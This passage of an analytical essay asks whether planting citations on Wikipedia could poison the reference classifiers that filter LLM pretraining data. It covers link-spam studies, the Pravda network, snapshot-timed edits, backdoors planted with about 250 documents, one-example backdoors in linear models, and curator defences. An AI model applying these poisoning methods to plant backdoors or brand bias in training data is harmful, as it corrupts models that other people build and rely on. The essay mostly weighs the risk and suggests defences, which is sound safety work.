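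Nofollow doesn't hide a page or prevent anyone from visiting it. Since March 2020, Google has treated it as a hint rather than a strict instruction for crawling and indexing.

A program that extracts addresses from a Wikipedia snapshot may never encounter the nofollow setting. The usual snapshots contain articles in wikitext, the simple markup that editors type, where a footnote contains only the address and details such as the title. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, adds nofollow later, when it turns the wikitext into a web page.

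A developer working from the finished web pages would see nofollow but have little reason to obey it. The setting is meant to guide search engine rankings, which is a different use from training a classifier. Wikipedia also applies it to links to both a government's census tables and a lime firm's shop, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Discarding every nofollow link would leave practically no positive examples.

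A reference classifier can therefore restore some value to links that Wikipedia had tried to make worthless to spammers. Spammers would benefit much less directly than they did from search engines, which credited the linked page itself.

### Whether developers used the lists

Wikipedia's blacklists are public, so a developer could download them and remove every matching address before collecting any pages. This would take very little work compared with downloading the pages. The published descriptions of the five releases discussed earlier don't mention doing this or removing deprecated domains from the positive examples. Ai2 came closest by using pages from fake news sites as negative examples for Dolma 1.7, but its description of the filter doesn't connect those sites with Wikipedia's lists.

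These descriptions are short, and a developer could have removed blacklisted domains without saying so. If the developers did not remove them, the blacklist helped their classifiers only by keeping links out of the snapshot. Links that editors had added before a domain was blacklisted, and that nobody had yet removed, would have remained candidates for training.

Removing blacklisted domains would also discard useful pages, because domains are blacklisted for many different reasons. A developer who applied today's blacklist to an old snapshot would lose archive.today's copies of respectable newspaper articles along with the spam. The developer would also lose pages that editors had whitelisted, unless the program checked the whitelist too. A larger problem is that the filter could still miss someone who plants a single citation, because sites are blacklisted when their promoters are persistent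 enough for someone to report them.

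## How planted citations get in and how long they last

The most detailed measurements of link spam on Wikipedia are from 2010 and 2011, by Andrew West and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. People who planted links then wanted readers and customers, not influence over language models, but the measurements still show how fast editors notice bad links and which kinds they miss.

### What editors caught in 2011

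For *Autonomous Link Spam Detection in Purely Collaborative Environments*, West, Agrawal and colleagues (2011) recorded 238,371 outside links as people added them to English Wikipedia articles during parts of February and March 2011. They identified spam by rollback, a quick form of undo that only trusted editors have and may use only on blatantly unproductive edits. Editors rolled back 1.5% of the links that led to ordinary web pages (2,865 of 188,210).

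An edit can contain both a link and unrelated vandalism, so the researchers kept only the 1,510 edits that added a single link. They read these and discarded any that involved a bot or changed more than the link and the words around it. That left 1,095 links they could confidently call spam. For comparison, they collected 4,867 links that trusted editors had added.

The 1.5% does not measure how common spam was, because it leaves out bad links that editors removed by other means and includes some edits that they rolled back for reasons unrelated to the link. Any planted footnote that nobody noticed would also be among the other 98.5%.

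"Spam" here means any link that broke Wikipedia's rules, including honest mistakes, and most of it wasn't commercial. Only one of the 1,095 spam links came from an editor with rollback rights.

The researchers used the two sets to train a program to recognise spam links from more than 40 characteristics. According to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2011), the number of other sites linking to the same address was the most useful characteristic, and properties of the linked page itself were less useful. This suggests that a reference classifier, which uses only the page's text, may have trouble distinguishing spam from legitimate references.

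The program caught 64% of the spam while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the good links. If 1.5% of new links were spam, 10,000 new links would include 150 spam links. The program would catch 96 of them and also flag about 49 good links, so about a third of the links it flagged would be good. West and colleagues therefore proposed that it should undo only the worst links automatically and rank the rest for people to check.

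A bad link faced several checks. The first was the spam blacklist, which then held about 17,000 patterns. Next came volunteers watching the feed of recent changes, who often reacted within seconds, and then editors with the article on their watchlists, who took between minutes and days. Ordinary readers were the last check.

Most spammers did badly against these defences. *Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* (2011), an earlier paper from the same group, found that spammers counted on their links staying up long enough to gather readers, but that editors removed them too soon. A seeder also needs a link that lasts, but doesn't need anyone to read it.

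### The test links of 2010

West, Hayati and colleagues also planted links themselves, in an experiment described in *Spamming for Science*. They used three Wikipedia accounts to add 341 links to an imitation online pharmacy whose checkout always failed. They designed the links to attract as many readers as possible before editors reacted.

The 341 links lasted an average of 93 seconds each, or less than nine hours in total. About 14,000 people saw them in that time, and the shop received 6,307 visits. Eight people tried to buy goods, worth $1,940 in total.

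In a parallel experiment, researchers at Curtin University in Australia used spamming software on 66,226 blogs and forums and got 7,772 links published. In a month, these links brought 2,059 visits and three attempted purchases. Wikipedia was a much more attractive target because each link there had brought about 18 visits, compared with about one visit for every four blog or forum links.

The researcher who ran the Wikipedia test told The Signpost in 2010 that it was an economic study of how many people see a spam link, click it and go on to buy something. Wikipedia banned him, and its arbitration committee later lifted the ban. The university's ethics board approved the study only after the experiment had taken place, partly because the board and the researchers had misunderstood each other. The case influenced the research guidelines that a Wikimedia Foundation committee drafted later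 that year.

The 93-second average applies to conspicuous links to a shop selling pills, which any editor would recognise as spam. A footnote to the lime firm's guide after a sentence about drying times is much harder to spot, and this experiment doesn't show how long one would last.

### What a link is worth

Since nofollow removed most of the search-ranking benefit, spammers on Wikipedia have had to rely on readers who click. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* counted 43.1 million clicks on links to other sites from about 4.5 billion page views on English Wikipedia between March 24 and April 21, 2019. The last column below divides the clicks by the number of links.

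| Position of the link | Links | Clicks in the month | Clicks per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official website in the summary box | 0.5 million | 9.8 million | 19 |
| Article text and "External links" list | 24.9 million | 16.2 million | 0.65 |
| References | 35.3 million | 14.2 million | 0.40 |

The average reference therefore got one click every two and a half months. Clicks varied widely, because a few articles have millions of readers, while half of all articles had fewer than 42 views that month.

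The study also used Google's advertising tools to estimate what website owners would have paid for the same number of clicks through search ads. The estimate was $7 million to $13 million a month for the 9.8 million clicks on official websites, and it didn't include clicks on references. At the same prices, $0.73 to $1.37 a click, the average reference would be worth 29 to 55 cents a month.

Few firms would bother to plant a citation for so little. A link from a popular article could be worth much more if the subject had a high price per click, and medicine's was among the highest. For a typical page, the reward has to be something else, such as the respectability of being cited in an encyclopedia. Another reward could be appearing in chatbots' answers. The best-known case where researchers suspect that motive involves a propaganda network rather than a firm.

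### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 90 websites that republish Russian state media and posts from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, often in machine translation. It began in 2014 and has published about six million articles. VIGINUM, the French government's watchdog for foreign disinformation, exposed it in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder in 2025, but the network was still running in March 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

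*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) is the fullest account of the network's presence in Wikipedia. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) produced it with CheckFirst, a Finnish company that collected the data. They found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites (some of them earlier versions) on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, though most were in two editions.

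| Wikipedia edition | Links to the network |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |

Editors had been adding these links faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Many were in biographies of politicians and soldiers, or in accounts of the war.

CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* asserts that the network aims to pollute both Wikipedia and language models, and that it succeeds. DFRLab is more cautious about Wikipedia but interprets some patterns as signs of coordination. Biographies of the same people cited the network in several languages, and new links appeared in bursts, such as those on Russian Wikipedia in October 2022 and September 2024.

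Neither pattern is strong evidence of planting. Editors who translate an article usually keep its footnotes, which would spread the same links across languages. Big news would also cause bursts, because editors add many footnotes in a short time. The bursts that DFRLab lists for the Russian and Ukrainian editions fall in different months, which would be unexpected if a single team were working on both.

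The Ukrainian articles also suggest that many of the editors were not working for the network. Ukrainian Wikipedia cited the network's sites in articles that covered Russian military losses and called the war an invasion. A pro-Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to write such articles. It seems more likely that editors were looking for a source on a particular battle or officer and found one from the network, which publishes a new article every few seconds.

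Professional writers have made the same mistake. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 sites outside the network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. The institute examined one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. Writers treated the network as a credible source on 81% of these pages and mentioned only its Russian origin on another 11%. Only 3% of the pages explained that it was part of an information operation. The remaining links were in places like comment sections.

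The sites that treated the network as credible included *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. Only about 5% of the sites examined were connected to the Russian state. If journalists with editors and fact-checkers cited these pages without recognising what they were, Wikipedia's volunteers could easily have done so too.

The network's operators are not known to have placed any of the 1,907 links, though they may well have placed some. To find out, someone would have to check whether a few accounts added many of the links and did little else. They could start from the data CheckFirst has published.

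Whether the editor adding a link has a conflict of interest hardly matters for a reference classifier, but it matters a lot for prevention. Conflict-of-interest rules don't stop editors who have no such conflict, while a warning that appears whenever anyone adds a listed domain would reach both groups. The Pravda network is not the only source of this kind. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes a study of links to four other outlets, all under US sanctions for trying to interfere in the 2020 presidential election.

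The scale was small, at least in English. If the 38 million addresses that RedPajama-V1's developers extracted had included all 133 English links, a random sample of 300,000 would have contained about one of them. Other editions have far fewer citations, so the 580 Ukrainian links would be a larger share of a classifier's possible examples.

The evidence on chatbots is mixed. In March 2025, DFRLab asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network's content. None warned about the network or declined to direct users to it, although some of their sources described it as an information operation. ISD says some studies have found leading models repeating the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, but its own test found that popular chatbots rarely cite the network's pages.

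These tests also can't show that the Wikipedia links had any effect, because a chatbot that searches the web can find a page published that morning even if Wikipedia doesn't cite it and no training corpus includes it. None of these studies examined companies, so they don't show whether firms now plant citations to get into chatbots' answers.

### Links that last

Newer research gives a better idea of how long less obvious links survive, though it doesn't measure link spam specifically. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, timed reverts on English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They searched edit summaries for phrases editors use when undoing an edit, and assumed that each revert undid the edit just before it. This makes editors look somewhat faster than they are, because the bad edit was sometimes an earlier one.

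The figures cover all kinds of reverted edits, from obscenities to disputed wording. Readers can compare them with the 2010 test and the survival times given earlier for unreliable sources and retracted papers.

| What editors removed or corrected | Time it took |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy links of 2010 | 93 seconds on average |
| Reverted edits of all kinds, 2021–22 | Half within 5 minutes, 90% within a day |
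| References to sources editors had already listed as unreliable | Median of about 45 days |
| References to the same sources in the year before listing | Median of about 146 days |
| Citations to retracted papers | Median of 3.68 years |

The times vary by a factor of more than a million, apparently because some problems are much easier to see than others. A pill advertisement is obvious at a glance. An editor has to know a news site to recognise that it is unreliable, and has to look up a paper to notice that it has been retracted.

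The figures for reverted edits and unreliable sources cover only material that someone removed, so the true survival times are longer. References can also last when editors know the source well. Baigutanova and colleagues found that most references to the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, two papers that editors had argued about for years, belonged to the long-lasting group.

The lime firm's footnote would probably fall somewhere in the middle of the table. It doesn't look like vandalism, so it would have a good chance of lasting at least a day.

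### The day of the snapshot

A link counts for a reference classifier if it is in the article when Wikipedia's software copies the article for the snapshot, even if an editor deletes the link a minute later.

Wikipedia produces a snapshot of its English edition twice a month. A link that appears at a random time and lasts 93 seconds has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being in one. The chance that at least one of the 341 pharmacy links got into a snapshot was about 2%.

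The number of bad links in a snapshot depends on how many people add and on how long they last:

bad links in the snapshot = bad links added per day × average number of days each one lasts

Even if editors remove 99% of spam links almost at once, nearly all the spam in a snapshot of Wikipedia can come from the 1% they miss. Suppose people add 1,000 promotional links a day, and editors remove 990 of them after 93 seconds on average, while the other ten last a year. A typical snapshot would then contain about one of the quickly removed links (990 × 93 seconds is a little more than a day) and 3,650 of the others.

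The calculation assumes that nobody times their edits to coincide with a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues studied what could happen if somebody did. The software copies articles on a predictable schedule, so someone could make an edit just before an article is copied, and the snapshot would include it even if it was removed soon after. They estimated that a bad edit could get into the snapshot this way in 6.5% of English articles. They used only public records and made no edits themselves.

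The researchers call the 6.5% estimate conservative because it allows only one attempt per article. But they also say limits on how fast accounts can edit, and blocks on those that misbehave, would probably prevent anyone from reaching it in practice. Most other language editions they studied were more exposed than the English one, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy and their schedules are easier to predict. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

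Carlini and colleagues focused on false or harmful text in the articles themselves, which developers often use directly as training data. Links are part of an article's text, so the result applies to them too. Planted links are less of a threat to a reference classifier, though, because the developer may sample only a small fraction of the links, and an attacker would have to get many edits past the editors at once to affect many examples.

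They propose two remedies, and told Wikipedia about both. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can tell when a given article's turn will come. If editors take an average time Δ to undo a bad edit and the copying takes a total time D, the share of articles this protects is

1 − Δ/D

With Δ at 2.5 hours, their figure for English Wikipedia, and D at 24 hours, that comes to about 90%.

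The other remedy is to hold back the finished snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Half of the edits that editors eventually revert are gone within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the share of these edits left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%.

A developer could get much the same protection without any change at Wikipedia by taking two snapshots a month apart and keeping only the links that appear in both. This would remove nearly all short-lived links, whether or not anyone had timed them to appear in a snapshot, but few of the links that last longer. If half of the references to an unreliable source disappear within 146 days and the rate of removal is constant, about 13% would disappear in the month between snapshots. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own remedies, which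 depend on somebody recognising the bad edit.

Checking the links also doesn't verify the content of the pages they lead to. In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues studied image collections that developers distribute as lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the images. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain controls what its old addresses return. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had exploited this and found none, but many images had changed for ordinary reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals.

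Cited pages can change in the same way. Image collections can address this by publishing a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that users can discard any file that no longer matches. Six of the ten collections in the study now do this. Hashes would work less well for web pages, because even a new advertisement or menu item changes the code. A developer could instead download an archived copy from around the date of the citation, if one exists, which would be closer to what the editor read.

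## Whether one citation can redefine "high quality"

The claim that one citation could make a seeder's own style count as "high quality" depends on six conditions:

1. The link is in the article when Wikipedia produces the snapshot.
2. The developer's training sample includes the cited page.
3. The page's text survives downloading and cleaning.
4. One positive example noticeably changes the classifier.
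5. The change lifts the seeder's other pages over the threshold.
6. Those pages change how the finished language model behaves.

The chance that all six hold is the product of each one's chance, given that the earlier ones hold. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used this method for another kind of planted text, comments posted on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a recent crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when a program extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for Dolma 3, a later version of Ai2's corpus. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%.

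Automated commenting is worrying because attempts on a million pages would leave about 1,300 comments in the corpus, whereas a single citation gives the seeder one attempt.

Of these conditions, the lime firm is most likely to meet the one about the snapshot, since a plausible footnote has a good chance of staying up until the snapshot is taken.

### The odds of being sampled

Weber and colleagues extracted 38 million addresses and downloaded 300,000 pages. If every address was equally likely to be chosen, each had a 0.79% chance (300,000/38,000,000). More than 99 times out of 100, the developer's program would not download the lime guide, and the citation would have no effect on the classifier.

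With links to k different pages, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0079)ᵏ

It takes 88 links to reach an even chance that at least one is sampled. If Wikipedia cited all two hundred of the firm's other pages, the chance would be about 80%, and the sample would contain 1.6 of them on average.

To supply 1% of the positive examples, a site would need 3,000 pages in the sample, which would take about 380,000 links. Someone adding 1,000 links a day would need more than a year, and editors would notice long before then. A few sites do have this many links. Archive.today had nearly 700,000 when English Wikipedia decided to remove it, but many editors had added them.

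The 0.79% figure could be somewhat low for a page that is still online. If the 300,000 includes only successful downloads and a quarter of the addresses were dead, a working page's chance would be 1.05%.

The odds would be very different if the developers had worked through the list in order. Each English article has about six of the 38 million addresses on average, so the first 300,000 would come from roughly 50,000 articles, or fewer if the oldest articles have more links than most. The sample would include every link in those articles and no others.

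### Downloading and cleaning

A program that follows the link has to receive the guide itself, not an error or a login page. The text then goes through CCNet's software, which removes repeated paragraphs, among other things. If the firm puts the same paragraph about its putty on every page, the software could remove that paragraph when the sample includes several of those pages, but it would find no repeat if the sample includes only one.

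Weber and colleagues don't say whether they also discarded cited pages that CCNet placed in its tail. If they did, a chatty guide might not have become a positive example. Otherwise, an ordinary page of English prose probably has a good chance of being included.

Evidence is mixed on whether cleaning removes planted text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use to feed useless or false material to crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a published pretraining corpus. Program code from one tool passed a public filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code, although two thirds of the tool's samples had serious faults.

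*Winter Soldier* (2025) reports the opposite result. A quality classifier from Nvidia rated all of the study's planted texts as low quality. However, the researchers hadn't tried to make those texts look natural, and the lime guide needs no such effort because it is a real guide.

### What one positive example changes

Suppose the guide is in the sample and its text is intact. Calculating its exact effect would mean training fastText twice, but a simpler classifier gives a good idea of the size. It gives each word a weight based on how many pages contain it:

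weight = ln((a + 1)/(N + 2)) − ln((b + 1)/(M + 2))

Here a is the number of the N positive examples that contain the word, and b is the number of the M ordinary pages that contain it. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. These weights, called smoothed log-odds, are a simplification of what fastText learns.

Now let the guide take the place of some other page in the sample. For a word that the guide contains and the other page doesn't, a rises by 1 and the weight rises by

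ln((a + 2)/(a + 1))

The next table applies this to four words, with invented counts for the first three. The last column gives the effect on z, the average that fastText turns into a score, for another page where the word makes up 1% of the text.

| Word in the guide | Other positives with the word | Rise in the word's weight | Rise in another page's z |
|---|---|---|---|
| your | 30,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 |
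| lime | 300 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| putty | 30 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| The firm's coined product name | 0 | 0.69 | 0.007 |

For common words, the guide's effect is far smaller than chance variation between samples. The number of pages containing a word like "your" would vary by about 160 between random samples of this size, which changes the word's weight by about 0.005, more than 150 times the guide's effect.

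The claim is about style, but RedPajama's classifier uses only single words, so it can detect the firm's choice of words but not its short sentences or numbered steps. The stylistic words it can detect are mostly ones such as "you", "your", "mix" and "then", which occur on so many other pages that one more page makes practically no difference.

One citation can substantially change the weight of only one word, the product's name. The firm's other two hundred pages all use that name, so they benefit too, even though the name has nothing to do with style. The guide also slightly raises the weight of "putty", which benefits every competitor who writes about putty.

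A coined word can only have this effect if fastText keeps it. The program drops words that occur fewer times in the training text than a set minimum. According to fastText's *List of options*, the default minimum is 1 for classifiers, which keeps every word, and 5 for word vectors. Weber and colleagues don't report their setting, but even a minimum of 5 would keep the name, because fastText counts occurrences, not pages, and the guide repeats the name many times.

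By default, fastText also treats each word as a unit and ignores its spelling. A product called "Limefast" would therefore gain nothing from resembling "lime", and any gain of its own wouldn't spread to similar names.

### A check against fastText's own rule

The training rule described earlier allows a rough check on the figure of 0.69. Each time fastText reads a positive example, the contribution w · v of a word that makes up a share f of the page rises by

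η(1 − s) · f · ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in w. The formula treats w as fixed during the step. Other pages keep correcting the vector of a common word, but nothing corrects the vector of a word that no other page contains, so its gains add up.

By default, fastText sets η to 0.1 and reads every example five times, so the total gain is at most 0.5 · f · ‖w‖². In the toy classifier with w = (2, −1), ‖w‖² is 5, and a name that makes up 1% of the guide would gain no more than 0.025. If ‖w‖² were 100, the limit would be 0.5, close to the simplified figure.

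### The firm's other pages

Suppose another of the firm's pages has 1,000 words, ten of which are the product's name. The guide's effect on that name raises the page's z by 0.007. Near the threshold of 0.25, this adds about 0.0013 to the score, which is enough to pass a page that scored 0.249 but not one that scored 0.24.

The simplification probably understates the effect. Because fastText averages the contributions of all the words on a page, it has to learn fairly large contributions to produce scores close to 0 or 1. If the effect were ten times larger, which is a generous allowance, pages that scored at least 0.237 would pass.

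Few pages are likely to be that close. In Lucy and colleagues' analysis of a similar classifier, 80% of pages scored between 0.002 and 0.38. If the values of z for those pages were evenly spaced, about 0.1% of all pages would be within 0.007 below the threshold, and about 1% would be within 0.07 below it. Of the firm's two hundred pages, that is 0.2 pages, or two with the generous allowance.

Those figures assume that the guide was in the sample. Multiplying them by 0.79%, the chance that it was, gives an expected gain of 0.0015 pages from the citation, or 0.015 with the allowance. The estimate is crude, but even another tenfold error would not be enough to support the claim.

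One page does change some of the filter's decisions, but not in a way that helps the seeder. RedPajama-V2 has scores for 24.5 billion English documents. Under the same assumption about spacing, even a change of 0.00001 in z would move about 34,000 of them across the threshold. Some would start to pass the filter and others would stop passing, and nearly all would belong to people with no connection to the firm.

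A page that crosses the threshold must also pass other filters. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, only 28.8% of pages with planted comments passed simple rules, such as those on length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of those that remained passed the quality classifier, which left 5.5% of the pages. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, with 7.2% passing every filter, so the filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the planting.

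What counts as "high quality" changes, sometimes a lot, when developers replace the whole set of positive examples. *Gaperon* describes a test in which researchers hid questions from two well-known exams for language models, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), in a large collection of web pages, then ranked everything with four classifiers. *DataComp-LM*'s classifier, which learned from 200,000 positive examples of instructions and simple explanations, put every exam question in its top 5%. The *Gaperon* team's own classifier did not noticeably favour them.

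### Where the claim is strongest

The calculation so far uses English Wikipedia and a large sample. A smaller language edition would help the seeder much more. If an edition cited only 30,000 pages and a developer downloaded all of them, the guide would be certain to be a positive example. The expected gain would then be 127 times as large as in English, or 0.2 pages (two with the generous allowance).

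The product's name still gains 0.69 with the smaller set. The effect on a word found in a tenth of the pages grows tenfold but remains negligible at 0.0003.

Graf and colleagues also warn that in languages with little text online, planted text could more easily make up a large share of it. This danger is so far hypothetical for reference classifiers, because Weber and colleagues used cited pages only for English. For French, German, Italian and Spanish, they trained classifiers on Wikipedia's own articles instead.

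A site with many cited pages has a better case than a site with one. If the sample contains j pages with a word that no other positive example uses, the word's weight rises by ln(j + 1):

| Pages from the site in the sample | Rise in the coined word's weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 |
| 3,000 | 8.0 |

Each further page adds less than the one before. With 3,000 pages, or 1% of the positives, a page where the word makes up 1% of the text would gain 0.08 in z. With the tenfold allowance it would gain 0.8, enough to raise a score of 0.13 to the threshold. About 22 of the firm's two hundred pages might then pass the filter.

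The weights of common words barely change even on this scale. If all 3,000 pages contain "your" and replace pages of which a tenth contained it, the word's weight rises by 0.09. The score of a page on which every fiftieth word is "your" would then rise by less than 0.002. Only sites with hundreds of thousands of citations, such as large newspapers, therefore have much influence on which pages a reference classifier scores highly, and they mainly contribute the vocabulary of their subjects.

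A classifier that also uses pairs of words would give the seeder more features to exploit. Most word pairs in a text are much rarer than the words in them, so a stock phrase that the firm repeats on every page could act like a coined word. Learning such phrases is the closest any of these classifiers comes to learning a style in the usual sense.

However, fastText assigns all pairs to a fixed number of slots, two million by default, and pairs in the same slot share a vector. A corpus of 300,000 pages would contain many more than two million different pairs, so the firm's phrases would share slots with unrelated pairs.

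The most effective route skips the classifier, as when Ai2 put MegaWika's cited pages directly into Dolma 1.7. Those 3.2 million documents equal about 8% of the 38 million addresses that RedPajama's developers found. A cited page was therefore perhaps ten times as likely to be in Dolma 1.7 as in RedPajama's training sample, though the two projects collected their pages differently. But the claim is about the firm's other pages, which this route doesn't add to the dataset.

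Ai2 probably used only part of MegaWika to train its filter. At about four bytes per token, the whole collection would have filled roughly 18 of the 25 gigabytes of training text, leaving little room for the other examples.

### Two hundred pages in a language model

Even if all two hundred pages got into the training data, they would not necessarily affect the finished model, though recent research gives more reason than before to worry that they would.

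Researchers used to describe the planted text needed to corrupt a model as a share of its training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that someone who controls 0.1% of the data can implant specific behaviours. For LLaMA, 0.1% would be 1.4 billion tokens, far more than any small firm could write.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase, which in this case was producing gibberish.

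The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The lime firm's two hundred pages fall between the number of documents that failed to plant a backdoor and the number that worked, but the comparison is misleading. A trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the training data, so no other text teaches the model to respond to it differently, whereas a way of writing about walls, or a preference for one brand of putty, competes with everything else the model reads on the subject. Souly and colleagues studied only a narrow set of backdoors. They didn't settle whether more complex behaviours need more documents, or test whether the backdoors survive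 the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to what a firm would want. They planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model then preferred that company's name in new sentences. Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

Two of their results suggest that the number of planted tokens matters here too. I calculated the token counts below from their reported rates.

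| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Shift in the raw model | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |

The planted share was ten times smaller in the larger model, but the number of planted tokens and the effect on the raw model were similar. Two hundred pages of 1,000 words also come to roughly 260,000 tokens. However, every planted text in the experiment stated the preference outright, while most of the firm's text explains how to mix mortar.

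The effect also faded during instruction tuning (later training on example requests and answers), and more so in larger models. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, and so looked most like ordinary prose, the effect on the largest model disappeared. Two hundred pages might therefore influence what a raw model predicts about lime putty, which few other pages cover, but they would probably affect a finished chatbot only slightly.

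### Whether a fixed number can corrupt a classifier

If 250 documents can corrupt a language model of any size, a small fixed number might also be enough to corrupt a linear classifier such as fastText. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single crafted example can plant a trigger in a linear classifier. If the trigger uses a feature that is always zero in the clean data, the classifier treats clean data exactly as it did before.

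A coined word is a feature of this kind, so the product's name gains 0.69 from one page whether the sample has 30,000 pages or 300,000, while the rest of the classifier hardly changes.

The proof has conditions that a web page can't easily meet, though. The numbers representing the crafted example have to be large enough, and the inputs meant to set off the trigger must carry it strongly too. With fastText, the shares of all the words on a page add up to 100%, which limits how large any page's numbers can be. A page could carry the trigger strongly only if the coined word made up much of its text, which would make the page useless to readers and easy to catch with rules against repetition.

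A trigger phrase of a few words can change everything a language model writes afterwards, but each occurrence of a coined word on a 1,000-word page supplies only a thousandth of the average that fastText uses.

Peinemann and colleagues confirmed their result on several datasets. One was for detecting spam e-mail and had about 2,000 training messages, each described by 57 numbers. On that dataset, the crafted example didn't need to be unusually large. The researchers didn't test fastText, and their crafted examples didn't have to correspond to a message that anyone could write.

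Older work on spam filters suggests a higher number. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that could make a learned spam filter ineffective by manipulating 1% of its training data. That attack aimed to break the filter rather than get one sender's messages through. For RedPajama's classifier, manipulating even 1% of the positives alone would require the 380,000 links calculated above.

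No published experiment appears to test the claim directly by planting pages among a quality filter's positive examples and measuring which other pages then pass. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both tested planted text against finished filters. A researcher could run the missing experiment with few resources by following RedPajama's recipe, training the classifier with and without one site's pages, and comparing the scores of the site's remaining pages.

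### What curators could do

Developers who prepare a corpus could limit how many positive examples come from any one domain. With a cap of ten pages, a site that would otherwise supply 3,000 pages could supply only ten, and the maximum gain for its coined words would fall from 8.0 to 2.4. A seeder would have to spread the pages over many domains, which would cost money and give Wikipedia's editors more chances to notice.

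A cap does not reduce the influence of a single citation and could slightly increase it. If a third of the sampled pages came from sites over the cap and the developer replaced them with others, the chance of drawing any given page from a small site would rise from 0.79% to about 1.2%. A cap would also reduce the number of newspaper pages, a change unrelated to spam that would affect which pages the classifier scores highly. None of the published descriptions of reference classifiers mentions a cap, and its effect on the finished models is unknown.

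Mixing cited pages with other positive examples reduces the influence of any one citation. If cited pages make up a quarter of a sample of 300,000, the chance of drawing a given cited page falls to 0.2%. Dolma 1.7's filter took its positive examples from seven sources. RedPajama-V2 includes scores from a second English classifier, trained on Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit, but not on cited pages.

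The mixture doesn't seem to make the training data worse. In Weber and colleagues' nine-crawl tests, the three corpora that used the mixed classifier averaged 35.9 to 36.7, no lower than the two that used the reference classifier, although their other rules differed. But each new source has its own weaknesses. Someone who can't get a link into Wikipedia may find it easier to collect upvotes on Reddit.

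Graf and colleagues suggest two checks based on where text comes from. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare captures of the same page over time to find text added later. Applied to cited pages, the second check would catch an owner who rewrites a page after Wikipedia cites it.

A curator who suspects a particular domain can remove its pages from the positives, retrain the classifier, and list the pages whose scores cross the threshold. FastText trains quickly, so this is practical even for dozens of domains. Any change to the sample moves some scores, so the curator would need to compare the result with that of removing the same number of random pages. FastText also trains on 12 threads by default, so two runs on identical data can produce slightly different weights. If a domain has only one page in the sample, that difference would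 probably hide the page's effect.

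## Whether a page can earn the score by imitation alone

The lime firm's owner could rewrite the firm's pages to use words the classifier already favours, rather than seek a Wikipedia citation that might slightly change which words it favours. Anyone can do this, because the score depends only on a page's text. The page doesn't have to be linked from Wikipedia or happen to be in the developer's sample.

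In the toy classifier from earlier, each replacement of "your" with "the" in a 1,000-word page raised z by 0.0038. Two replacements would therefore raise z slightly more than including the guide in the training sample did, which was by about 0.007. Even with the tenfold allowance for the guide's effect, 19 replacements would be enough to match it. The toy classifier's numbers are invented, but the owner does have the advantage of controlling every word on the firm's own pages.

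A page well below the threshold needs much more work. To raise a score from 0.10 to 0.25, z has to rise by

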